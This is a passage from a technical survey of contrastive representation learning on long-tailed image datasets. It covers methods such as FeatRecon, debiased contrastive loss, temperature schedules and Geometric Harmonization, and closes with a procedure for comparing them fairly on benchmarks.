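where $d$ is the distance. The true centre could be up to $\varepsilon_c$ further from the sample than the estimate is, and up to $\varepsilon_c$ nearer to a negative, so the two errors add up to $2\varepsilon_c$. The sample therefore needs an extra margin of that size to reach the same loss.

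One option is to set the radius in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, like the standard error of a mean. The smallest ImageNet-LT class then gets a radius 16 times that of the largest. A wider margin keeps other classes away from the whole region around a tail centre, but it doesn't show which side of the centre the missing images are on.

### Filling the region with synthetic features

FeatRecon, the method of Yi and colleagues, fills the region around each class centre with synthetic embeddings. Their theorem predicts that equal class sizes restore the regular simplex, so they add embeddings until the classes are balanced. Each round has four steps:

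1. For each class, estimate the centre $\hat\mu_k$ and the angle $\hat\theta_k$ that contains 99% of its training embeddings. Together they define a cap on the sphere.
2. For a tail class, find the most similar head classes and mix their statistics into its own.
3. Draw synthetic embeddings inside the adjusted cap.
4. Train with SupCon on the real and synthetic embeddings, alongside a logit-adjusted classifier, and then estimate the caps again.

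With $w_c$ as weights that favour large and similar head classes, and $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the adjustment in step 2 is

$$\mu_k' = \eta\,\hat\mu_k + (1-\eta)\sum_c w_c\,\hat\mu_c, \qquad \theta_k' = \eta\,\hat\theta_k + (1-\eta)\sum_c w_c\,\hat\theta_c$$

To draw an embedding, FeatRecon picks an angle $\theta$ within the cap and a random unit vector $\nu$ perpendicular to the centre, and computes

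$$x = \cos\theta\,\frac{\mu_k'}{\|\mu_k'\|} + \sin\theta\;\nu$$

It limits each cap's angular radius to half the angle between two simplex centres, which is about 45 degrees with many classes. If the centres reach their simplex positions, the caps can't overlap.

The five-image example above shows why borrowing the angle from head classes makes sense. The training embeddings lie about 32 degrees from their own mean, while unseen ones would lie about 41 degrees from it, so a cap fitted only to the training embeddings would miss many of the unseen ones.

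Borrowing the centre is riskier because it moves the estimated tail centre towards nearby head classes, so the synthetic embeddings extend the tail class's region into some of the space between them. This helps if the missing tail images resemble those head classes, but otherwise the loss pushes head images out of a region where they belonged.

Another weakness is that the random directions cover all perpendicular directions equally, whereas real images vary in only some of them. A synthetic embedding also isn't computed from an image, so while it can reserve space for the tail class, it can't help the encoder learn which features of an unseen photograph should place it there.

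In an ablation on CIFAR-100-LT, a logit-adjusted classifier alone reached 50.2% accuracy, and adding SupCon raised this to 51.1%. Balancing the classes with copies of existing embeddings gave only 51.2%, while balancing them with synthetic embeddings gave 52.3%. The spread of the new embeddings therefore seems to matter more than their number. Every run with synthetic embeddings kept the pull towards head classes, so the ablation doesn't show whether that pull helps.

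### Which repairs the objection affects

The objection applies most directly to TSC, which moves the training images of a tail class towards a fixed point chosen using their centre. It also applies to the fully balanced loss of Jeong and colleagues, which has no fixed targets but has the same evenly spaced optimum for the training images.

The results for both methods suggest that any such harm is small on average. More even spacing came with higher accuracy on the few group, by 0.9 points for TSC over KCL and 1.3 points for the fully balanced loss over BCL. If moving poorly estimated centres were the main danger, random targets should have hurt the few group most, but it lost only 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the many group and 0.9 for the medium group. These averages could still hide serious harm to a few tail classes that closely resemble a head class.

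ProCo pulls tail anchors towards an unreliable centre and underestimates how widely the class spreads, though it doesn't force the centres into an even arrangement. For two classes that follow von Mises-Fisher distributions, Du and colleagues prove that the extra loss grows in proportion to the errors in the centre and in $1/\kappa$. Since the centre error shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$, a class with 5 images has about ten times the centre error of one with 500.

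Subclass balancing largely avoids the objection because it leaves tail classes whole and doesn't estimate positions for them, but it also doesn't supply the missing variety. FeatRecon takes the problem into account but depends on the same five images to find the tail centre and its neighbours.

The extra tail-class images in the full ImageNet would allow a direct test of this objection. The test would measure the angle from each tail class's held-out centre to the nearest head centre, before and after a repair. If the training centre moves away from that head class while the held-out centre moves closer to it, the objection holds for that class.

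### Aligning features with classifier weights

Well-placed class centres help only if the classifier uses them. On balanced data, training a network with cross-entropy tends to align each classifier weight vector with its class mean, measured from the mean of all classes. *Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2026) shows that this alignment fails on long-tailed data, even with methods designed to restore the simplex.

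They estimate the cost in an idealised case where the class means and the weights each form a regular simplex, but every weight vector is at an angle $\alpha$ to its class mean. With a small amount of noise $\sigma$ in the features, the error probability behaves like $\exp(-\beta/\sigma^2)$, so a larger $\beta$ is better. They prove that

$$\beta \le \cos^2\!\alpha \cdot \frac{K}{4(K-1)}$$

A misalignment of 30 degrees therefore reduces the best possible $\beta$ by at least 25%, and one of 45 degrees halves it.

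The simplest repair adds the average of $1-\cos\alpha$ over all classes to the loss. A second rotates the weights towards the class means, and a third removes the part of the gradient that turns them away. The three repairs raised the accuracy of several existing methods by 1.0 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-LT and by 0.2 to 0.8 points on ImageNet-LT. Reversing the sign of the added term, so that training increased the misalignment, lowered accuracy. This is evidence that alignment itself affects accuracy.

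Wang and colleagues did not add their repairs to SupCon, KCL, TSC or BCL, so the benefit for contrastive training is untested. A benefit is most plausible when a classifier trains alongside the contrastive loss, because SupCon contains no classifier weights and can move the class means without moving the weights to match. A probe trained afterwards on the frozen encoder can learn its own weights.

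Alignment could also counter the merging of classifier weights that Fang and colleagues describe, in which the network gives all small classes equal probabilities for every image. Pulling each weight towards its class mean would separate the weights, provided that the means differ. But if a class has only five images, the error in its mean carries over to the aligned weight. If that mean is 19 degrees off, the same formula gives a bound about 10% lower than for the true mean, even when the weights match the training data perfectly.

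## Training without labels

All the repairs above use labels to identify which images share a class. Without labels, InfoNCE can't exclude class collisions, which are negatives from the anchor's own class. Head-class anchors have many of these, so head images push each other apart, while images of the same tail class are rarely each other's negatives. Imbalance still harms encoders trained without labels less than those trained with them. But they do worse on tail classes than on head classes, and several methods try to narrow this gap by estimating which images are rare.

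### Negatives from the anchor's own class

CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100 has 10,847 training images. With a batch of 512 images, each anchor has 1,022 negatives, two views of each of the other 511 images. An anchor from the largest class, which has 500 images, has an average of about 47 negatives from its own class. For the smallest class, which has 5 images, the average is about 0.4, and 82% of such anchors have none.

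These counts understate the effect on head classes, because images of the same class tend to resemble each other. Suppose a head-class anchor has cosine 0.5 to the other images of its class and 0 to everything else. At a temperature of 0.2, each negative from the anchor's own class weighs 12 times as much as any other negative, so the 4.6% of negatives from that class supply 37% of the push. For an anchor from the smallest class, the share of the push from its own class is below 0.5% on average.

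InfoNCE spreads head classes out, whereas SupCon contracts them. InfoNCE hardly pushes images of a tail class apart, but it doesn't pull them together either. They end up close only if the encoder gives them similar features, and it may have learned most of those features from head images.

Class collisions can help as well as harm. In the two-class experiments of Mildenberger and colleagues, SupCon recovered once the loss pushed majority images apart from one another. Pushing head images apart also makes the encoder represent how they differ, which can produce features that help with tail classes too. But a head class that is more spread out is harder to separate from its neighbours.

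### Even spacing of images and even spacing of classes

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization*, distinguish two kinds of uniformity. Sample-level uniformity, which InfoNCE favours, spaces images evenly over the sphere, while category-level uniformity gives every class an equal region. The two coincide on balanced data. On CIFAR-100-LT, sample-level uniformity would give the largest class about 4.6% of the sphere and the smallest about 0.05%, compared with 1% for each class under category-level uniformity.

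Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that has two outputs. As the imbalance ratio rises from 1 to 64, the head classes occupy more of the circle. Two dimensions exaggerate this effect. To become 100 times larger, a region on a circle must be 100 times wider, but a round region on a sphere in 128 dimensions needs a radius only about 4% larger. If the embeddings effectively use only 10 dimensions, the radius must be about 67% larger.

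Even spacing of images also doesn't imply that tail classes merge. Two tail images would be as far from each other as two head images are. For merging, Zhou and colleagues rely on a lemma about a lower bound on the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{\mu} - \sqrt{V} - O(J^{-1/2}) + \log\frac{J}{K}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{\mu}$ is the cross-entropy of a classifier that uses the class means as its weights, $V$ is the average spread within classes, $J$ is the number of negatives and $K$ is the number of classes. The lemma assumes that all head classes have one size, all tail classes have another, and the embedding has at least $K$ dimensions. As the ratio of head to tail class size goes to infinity, the bound is lowest when all tail-class means coincide. This follows from Fang and colleagues' result on minority collapse under cross-entropy.

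The lemma is weak evidence about real encoders. The arrangement that minimises a lower bound may not minimise the loss itself, and the proof doesn't account for the spread term, which lowers the bound as classes spread out. Zhou and colleagues describe the infinite ratio as an extreme case meant to show a trend. For a single head class, Nguyen and colleagues' theorem is more informative because it gives a finite threshold, though that threshold is far above the imbalance in the benchmarks.

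Measurements of trained encoders are inconclusive. With SimCLR on CIFAR-100-LT, Zhou and colleagues found an average distance between class means of 1.18 at an imbalance factor of 10, 1.23 at 50 and 1.00 at 100. Their repair raised the distance at 100 to 2.80. Means of unit-length embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so these distances must also reflect feature length, and some of the increase may come from longer features rather than wider angles.

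### Are encoders trained without labels robust?

*Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained encoders on several datasets ranging from balanced to long-tailed. Supervised encoders lost a lot of accuracy as the imbalance grew, but contrastive encoders stayed stable and separated all classes about equally well. This result led Kang and colleagues to develop k-positive contrastive learning.

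Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, ran the size-matched comparison that the standard benchmarks lack. They trained encoders on balanced and skewed subsets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with equal numbers of images, using imbalance factors of up to 100 and 400. Linear classifiers trained on balanced labels then tested the frozen features. If $A(n,r)$ is the accuracy after training on $n$ images, where $r$ is the size of the smallest class divided by that of the largest, the relative loss is

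$$\Delta(n,r) = \frac{A(n,1) - A(n,r)}{A(n,1)}$$

This loss was smaller for encoders trained without labels in every configuration, but supervised encoders were still more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large.

The self-supervised methods were MoCo v2, which uses InfoNCE with a memory queue, and SimSiam, which matches two views of an image and has no negatives. The table shows some of their results. The transfer rows give average accuracy after fine-tuning on four datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and pets.

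| Method and test | Balanced training | Skewed training |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 with five rare classes | 85.8 ± 0.2 | 84.3 ± 0.2 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 with a long tail | 82.0 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 0.3 |
| SimSiam, transfer from ImageNet | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| MoCo v2, transfer from ImageNet | 80.2 | 80.3 |

The SimSiam results show that training without labels can be robust, but they provide no evidence about negatives. The MoCo v2 results are more relevant here.

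Liu and colleagues suggest that labels limit what an encoder learns from the head classes. A supervised encoder needs only the features that distinguish the head classes from each other, while a self-supervised encoder also learns other regularities in head images, some of which help to recognise tail classes.

They tested this with altered CIFAR-10 images. Each of five frequent classes had 5,000 images, whose left half determined the label and whose right half came from a random image. Each of five rare classes had 10 images, with a blank left half and the informative content on the right. An encoder could therefore learn about right halves mainly from frequent images, where the right half didn't affect the label. A classifier trained on 25,000 additional images of the rare classes reached 70.1% accuracy on those classes with SimCLR's features and 44.3% with supervised features. Supervised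 training on the 50 rare images alone gave 36.5%. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but they designed it to make the effect large.

Zhou and colleagues reply that contrastive learning is still vulnerable to long-tailed data. They trained SimCLR on long-tailed datasets and tested it with a linear probe on balanced labels. For CIFAR-100-LT, they divided the classes into the 34 largest, 33 middle and 33 smallest instead of using the usual groups based on image counts.

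| Training data | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 10 | 57.9 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 100 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-LT | 41.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

The few group does worse than the many group, and on CIFAR-100-LT the gap grows from 3.8 to 7.3 points as the imbalance increases. But classes in the few group also have 79% to 90% fewer images in the more imbalanced version, so the wider gap could come from the shortage of images as much as from the contrastive loss.

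Most of these findings don't conflict. Liu and colleagues show that imbalance harms self-supervised encoders slightly, but less than it harms supervised ones when the total amount of data is equal. Zhou and colleagues show that a self-supervised encoder does worse on tail classes than on head classes. The results do contradict the stronger claim that contrastive features separate all classes about equally well, since a gap of 7 to 10 points isn't negligible.

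The gap on ImageNet-LT is much smaller than the 30-point gap between the many and few groups in Jeong and colleagues' SupCon runs, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues' probe had 100 labelled images of every class, while the classifier in the SupCon runs had as few as five for the rarest classes.

### The debiased contrastive loss

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for class collisions without knowing which negatives are involved. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a random image belongs to the anchor's class. The correction works as follows:

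1. Average $\exp(z_i \cdot z/\tau)$ over all images. This average equals $\rho$ times the average over the anchor's class plus $1-\rho$ times the average over all other classes.
2. Rearrange the equation to get the average over other classes, which is the one the loss needs.
3. Estimate the overall average from the $N$ negatives in the batch, and the average over the anchor's class from its second view.
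4. If the result is below $e^{-1/\tau}$, the lowest possible value, use $e^{-1/\tau}$ instead. Otherwise the loss could require the logarithm of a negative number.
5. Multiply the result by $N$ and use it in place of the sum over negatives.

Written out, with $j(i)$ as the second view, the loss is

$$g_i = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{z_i\cdot z_n/\tau} - \rho\, e^{z_i\cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau}\right),\; e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

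$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau}}{e^{z_i\cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau} + N g_i}$$

The correction raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.3 points on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs. With $\rho = 0.01$, it raised the accuracy of a related contrastive method from 73.6% to 74.6% on 100 balanced ImageNet classes.

The derivation assumes that all classes are equally common, so one value of $\rho$ fits every anchor. On CIFAR-100-LT, the correct value ranges from about 4.6% to 0.05%. A setting of 1%, which would be correct for 100 balanced classes, is within a factor of two of the correct value for only 30 of the dataset's 100 classes.

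How much this matters depends on the temperature. Suppose an anchor has cosine 0.9 to its second view, 0.5 to other images of its class and 0 to everything else. The true average over other classes is then 1. The table compares this average with the estimates for CIFAR-100-LT, with and without the correction.

| Anchor's class | Temperature | No correction | Corrected with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
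| Largest | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Smallest | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Largest | 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| Smallest | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The errors are small at a temperature of 0.5, which Chuang and colleagues used for SimCLR. At 0.2, the correction removes almost 90% of the negatives' contribution to the denominator for a tail anchor that had hardly any collisions. Using each class's true share wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a second view is usually much closer to the anchor than another photograph of the same class is. For the largest class at 0.2, the true share of 4.6% would make the estimate negative, so it would be set to the lower limit.

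Even with a perfect estimate, head classes would still dominate the negatives, so a tail anchor would receive most of its push from head images. The correction changes the overall size of the repulsion term but not the relative weights of the negatives.

Chuang and colleagues consider the loss robust to imbalance because it improved results on several datasets whose classes weren't perfectly balanced, but none of those datasets was a long-tailed benchmark. They also warn that smaller groups may suffer from the same biases as under the standard loss.

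*I-Con* (2025) objects that subtracting part of the denominator means the shares no longer form a true probability distribution, which makes the method harder to extend to clustering or supervised tasks. It proposes leaving the shares unchanged and adding uncertainty to the target, so that the anchor's second view is no longer the only image that counts as a match. If this uncertainty is spread evenly over all images, most of it falls on head images, so this version doesn't account for rarity either.

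### Pruning the network to find rare features

Other repairs use the encoder's own behaviour to infer which images are rare. Jiang and colleagues proposed self-damaging contrastive learning in 2021, assuming that a network forgets tail images more easily than head images when it loses some of its weights. *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method makes a pruned copy of the encoder after every epoch and contrasts the full network's embeddings with the copy's. If pruning changes an image's embedding a lot, its two views match less well, so the image has a higher loss and more influence on training. The method needs twice as much memory as SimCLR.

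Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, explain why this might work. In their model, each input combines a few of $d$ hidden features with noise, and a small transformer with $m$ neurons learns from it. Feature $j$ appears with a frequency proportional to $\epsilon_j$. After training, the weight that a neuron gives to one of its main features scales with $\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max}$, so neurons that specialise in rare features have small weights. The number of neurons that specialise in a single feature is at least of the order of

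$$m \cdot d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

With 10 features and 10,000 neurons, the lower bound is about 1,000 neurons per feature if all features are equally frequent, but only about 1 if the most common feature is twice as frequent as the rarest. The true number could be much larger.

Pruning the smallest neurons therefore mostly removes those that detect rare features, which raises the loss on images with those features. The method prunes only when computing embeddings and still updates every weight, so the resulting updates strengthen the pruned neurons. The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons for the rarest feature, which nobody can guarantee in a real network.

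Liao and colleagues tested this version of pruning with a linear probe. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the largest fifth and the smallest fifth of classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no pruning | Accuracy, pruning | Gap, no pruning | Gap, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, factor 100 | 74.2 ± 0.8 | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 5.7 ± 1.4 | 5.6 ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 100 | 47.1 ± 0.5 | 54.9 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 0.2 |
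| ImageNet-LT | 63.2 | 65.1 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, pruning raised accuracy by 7 points but left the gap unchanged, so most of that gain must come from something other than better treatment of rare classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, overall accuracy rose by 7.8 points while the gap shrank by 2.7, so common classes benefited there too.

Other groups that tested the original method found smaller gains. Zhou and colleagues measured an improvement from 50.7% to 52.9% on CIFAR-100-LT and a slight decline from 36.7% to 36.3% on ImageNet-LT. Kukleva and colleagues also found modest gains on CIFAR-100-LT, and mixed results on a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes.

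### Alternating the temperature

Kukleva and colleagues argue that head and tail classes need different temperatures, and they don't try to identify rare images. At a high temperature, the encoder can lower its loss by separating large groups of images using simple features. This suits head classes but can merge a few tail images into a neighbouring group. At a low temperature, the nearest negatives dominate, so the encoder has to learn details that distinguish similar images.

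They first tested this with a little supervision on CIFAR-10-LT, using a temperature of 1.0 for anchors from the five largest classes and 0.1 for the rest. For the head and tail class they examined, this preserved the head class's benefit from a high temperature and gave the tail class better accuracy than any constant temperature did. Without labels, they vary the temperature for all images together:

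$$\tau(t) = \tau_- + (\tau_+ - \tau_-)\,\frac{1+\cos(2\pi t/T)}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the epoch. The temperature starts at $\tau_+ = 1.0$, falls to $\tau_- = 0.1$ and returns to 1.0 over $T = 400$ epochs. Accuracy peaked about 70% of the way through a cycle, when the temperature had risen back to about 0.4, so the paper recommends stopping training there.

On CIFAR-100-LT, the accuracy of a probe trained on five labelled images per class rose from 25.7% to 28.9% with SimCLR. SimCLR scored 50.7% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, probably largely because they trained their probe on 500 labelled images per class. Absolute scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method and dataset.

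The exact schedule isn't essential. In a comparison on CIFAR-10-LT with temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5, random temperatures raised accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3%, and the cosine schedule raised it to 72.3%. This supports the idea that alternating between the two kinds of task helps. The benefit may fade when the imbalance is extreme. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 150, MoCo's probe accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 22.8%, although its accuracy on a nearest-neighbour test rose by 1.4 points.

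### Geometric Harmonization

Geometric Harmonization, the repair of Zhou and colleagues, aims for category-level uniformity by replacing the missing labels with estimated ones:

1. Train with InfoNCE until the embeddings have some structure. On CIFAR-100-LT, this takes 500 of the 1,000 epochs.
2. Fix $G$ evenly spaced points $M_1, \dots, M_G$ on the sphere. The default is 100, whatever the true number of classes.
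3. For every image, compute a soft assignment $q$ to these points from its similarity to each of them, using a softmax with temperature 0.1.
4. Estimate from these assignments what share of the images each point should receive.
5. Adjust the assignments to match those shares, using the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the required totals. Call the result $\hat q$.
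6. Train the encoder with the loss below, and repeat from step 3.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} - \frac{w}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat q_{ig} \log q_{ig}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training images and $w$ is the weight of the added term, 1 by default. If the images of a head class share one point, the added term draws them together and counteracts the spreading caused by class collisions. This frees space for tail classes, which gather around their own points.

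Step 4 distinguishes the method from earlier clustering methods, which give every cluster the same number of images. On long-tailed data, clusters of equal size split head classes and force tail classes to share a cluster. Two such methods, SeLa and SwAV, reached 50.5% and 52.2% on CIFAR-100-LT, while Geometric Harmonization reached 54.0% and plain SimCLR 50.7%. Geometric Harmonization reached 53.1% without the estimated shares and 53.3% without the fixed points.

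The method depends on how well the estimated groups match the true classes. Zhou and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.28 with SimCLR and 0.50 with this method. Their theorem assumes that every estimated label matches the true class, so it applies only loosely here. The proof also shows only that the gradient vanishes when the classes are evenly spaced, which doesn't prove that the loss is lowest there.

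The next table compares the repairs on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. Zhou and colleagues trained and probed all the models. The table includes boosted contrastive learning, which treats images with a persistently high loss as likely tail images and augments them more strongly.

| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 55.0 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| With temperature schedule | 55.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 52.0 |
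| With pruned copy | 57.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| With Geometric Harmonization | 57.4 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Boosted contrastive learning | 59.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Boosted, with Geometric Harmonization | 59.5 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

The overall scores vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so the differences are probably real. Geometric Harmonization raises the few group's score by 4.5 points and the many group's by 2.4. On ImageNet-LT, it adds 4.0 points on the few group and leaves the many group almost unchanged, as expected from a repair that moves space from head classes to tail classes. On balanced CIFAR-100, where there is no imbalance to correct, it makes almost no difference (66.4% against 66.8%).

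Boosted contrastive learning does better than Geometric Harmonization here without changing how the loss weights negatives. It uses stronger augmentation, which mainly gives the encoder more varied views of images that are difficult for it. This result suggests that the lack of variety in tail images matters at least as much as their position on the sphere.

The gain from Geometric Harmonization shrinks if labels become available later. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders with a logit-adjusted classifier on CIFAR-100-LT, SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy from 46.6% without pretraining to 49.8%. Adding Geometric Harmonization raised it to 50.8%, a gain about a third as large.

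### Estimating rarity from density

Liu and colleagues look for rare images in sparse parts of the embedding space. They give image $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{K}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j),\,h\big)\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is a Gaussian of width $h$ and $\alpha$ is positive. The sum is large if many other embeddings are nearby, so isolated images get more weight. The weights don't change the loss itself. They decide which images count most in a regulariser called sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours network weights whose loss stays low under small changes. The aim is to reduce overfitting on rare images.

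On CIFAR-10 with five rare classes, the unweighted regulariser raised SimSiam's accuracy from 84.3% to 84.7%, and the weighted one raised it to 85.6%, close to the 85.8% from balanced data of the same size. SimSiam has no negatives, so this improvement did not come from changing repulsion.

Density is a poor guide to class frequency if InfoNCE spreads images evenly, because every image then has about the same number of neighbours. An isolated image may also be an unusual member of a head class. *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) instead estimates frequency for groups of images. It learns prototypes that reflect the imbalance of the unlabelled data, then uses them to rebalance the training of a second network.

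### Adding unlabelled images

When tail images are too few or too alike, new unlabelled images have to be selected for what the dataset lacks. Images collected at random usually have a long tail of their own. *Improving Contrastive Learning on Imbalanced Seed Data via Open-World Sampling* (2021) reports that adding them improves overall accuracy but has only a small and unreliable effect on the balance between classes.

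Outside images can help even if they don't belong to the dataset's classes. An encoder can first learn a well-separated space using selected outside images, then continue training on the original data. In the second stage, the earlier encoder can help choose and weight positives and negatives. Outside images also reduce the head classes' share of the negatives. If they make up half of a batch, and all negatives are equally similar to a tail anchor, head classes contribute about half as much of the repulsion on that anchor. But outside images can't show what a rare species looks like, so any benefit for that species has to come from more general features or better spacing.

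### Learning from captions

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, learns from images paired with captions. One InfoNCE loss matches each image to its own caption, using the other captions in the batch as negatives. A second matches each caption to its own image, using the other images as negatives. Web data contains far more dogs than platypuses, but *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen et al., 2024) found that CLIP tolerates this imbalance better than supervised classifiers do.

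Their explanation is that each batch contains only some of the concepts in the data. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all classes at every step, so the head classes are always present. CLIP in effect solves a new classification problem with each batch, which limits the influence of the head classes. They also found that more descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts make the model more robust.

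The changing set of concepts can't fully explain why CLIP differs from SimCLR, because SimCLR's batches also contain only some of the classes. Unlike SimCLR, CLIP learns from captions. Two photographs of platypuses have captions with similar meanings, so the caption embeddings lie close together, and the loss indirectly pulls the photographs' embeddings towards each other. A descriptive caption also connects a rare animal to common words such as "fur" and "beak", whose meaning the model can learn from millions of other images.

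Class collisions remain, since many captions in a large batch may describe dogs. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) adapts the debiased loss to this setting by replacing the single $\rho$ with a probability $\rho(c)$ that depends on the anchor's class $c$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of all data and $\mathcal{D}_c$ that of class $c$, the true negatives follow

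$$\mathcal{E}_c = \frac{1}{1-\rho(c)}\,\mathcal{D} - \frac{\rho(c)}{1-\rho(c)}\,\mathcal{D}_c$$

For example, a common finding in medical reports would then get a large correction, and a rare one would get almost none. This removes the error caused by using one probability for every class, but most of the remaining negatives still come from head concepts.

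## Deciding whether a repair is worth using

Most repairs to the contrastive loss raise accuracy on the large benchmarks by about a point or less. Longer training, more augmentation or a different classifier can each change accuracy by several points, so published scores rarely show whether a repair is worth using. In matched runs, balancing both the negatives and the anchors gives a small gain that is probably real. Adding a contrastive branch to a corrected classifier raises accuracy by zero to about three points. In a controlled test that started from a large pretrained model, SupCon did not improve accuracy.

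### How far training choices move a score

PaCo, the loss with a learnable centre for every class, has a published accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet-LT, but Ma and colleagues note that this took 400 epochs. When Jeong and colleagues trained both PaCo and BCL for 90 epochs, PaCo reached 48.9% and BCL reached 56.0%. PaCo's published score is therefore a point higher than BCL's 90-epoch score, but PaCo is 7 points behind when both are trained for the same number of epochs.

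Most of PaCo's published accuracy doesn't depend on a contrastive loss. Balanced softmax (the logit-adjusted cross-entropy described earlier) reached 55.0% on its own after 400 epochs. PaCo scored 2.0 points higher, which is a quarter of the difference between PaCo's two scores.

The retrained score may understate how well PaCo can perform, because a 90-epoch run puts it at a disadvantage if its settings suit 400 epochs. The score is useful mainly to someone who can train for only about 90 epochs.

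Training length affects other methods too. On iNaturalist, *BCE3S* lists ProCo at 73.5% after 90 epochs and 75.8% after 400. The published score of a single method also varies between lists. For BCL's accuracy on ImageNet-LT, *BCE3S* gives 55.6%, Ma and colleagues give 56.0%, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 57.1% in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. Terven and colleagues warn that their list mixes networks, schedules and augmentations.

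The table gives overall accuracy for the main methods that use labels, all with a ResNet-50. "Retrained" means Jeong and colleagues ran the method for 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT and 100 on iNaturalist.

| Method | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCL | 51.5 | 68.6 | Published |
| TSC | 52.4 | 69.7 | Published |
| Subclass balancing | 53.4 | 70.8 | Published |
| PaCo | 57.0 | 73.2 | Published, 400 epochs |
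| PaCo | 48.9 | 67.2 | Retrained |
| BCL | 56.0 | 71.3 | Retrained |
| Fully balanced loss (FBCL) | 56.6 | 72.2 | Retrained |
| ProCo | 57.1 | 72.3 | Retrained |
| Decoupled loss with matching of small crops | 57.7 | 72.0 | Published, 200 epochs on ImageNet-LT |
| *BCE3S* | 57.9 | 74.0 | Published, 200 and 180 epochs |
| Aligned loss of Ma and colleagues | 59.7 | 75.6 | Published, two to four views per image |

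The losses seem to improve down the table, but the training recipes also improve, so only the retrained rows are close to a like-for-like comparison.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Use the same backbone, batch size, augmentation, number of views and number of epochs for every method. Count the views that pass through the encoder, because a two-branch model with three views per image costs about three times as much per epoch as a classifier with one.

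2. Give every run the same classifier correction, and include a run with no contrastive term. Without that run, the comparison can rank contrastive losses but can't show that any of them is needed.

3. Tune the learning rate and loss weight equally hard for each method, on a balanced validation set. Fix the schedule in advance and score the final checkpoint on the test set once. Picking the best checkpoint by test accuracy favours whichever method fluctuates most.

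4. Run at least three seeds. If runs vary by 0.3 points, three per method are enough to detect a 1-point difference about 80% of the time, but a half-point difference takes about seven.

5. Pair the runs where possible. When Terven and colleagues retrained only the classifier on ImageNet-LT, accuracy varied by 0.6 points between seeds before the change and 0.8 after it. Each pair shared an encoder, so the difference within pairs varied by only about 0.2.

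6. Report the many, medium and few groups as well as overall accuracy, and check that they agree. On ImageNet-LT, the three scores weighted by 39.1%, 47.3% and 13.6% should give the overall score.

### Changing only the contrastive term

Jeong and colleagues follow most of this procedure in their two-branch runs, since they change only the contrastive term. The table gives the means and standard deviations of their scores over three runs.

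| Contrastive term | ImageNet-LT, all | ImageNet-LT, few | iNaturalist, all | iNaturalist, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE (SimCLR) | 55.2 ± 0.2 | 36.2 ± 0.1 | 70.1 ± 0.2 | 69.9 ± 0.3 |
| SupCon | 55.8 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.5 | 70.4 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 0.5 |
| BCL | 56.0 ± 0.1 | 36.2 ± 0.1 | 71.3 ± 0.6 | 71.1 ± 0.2 |
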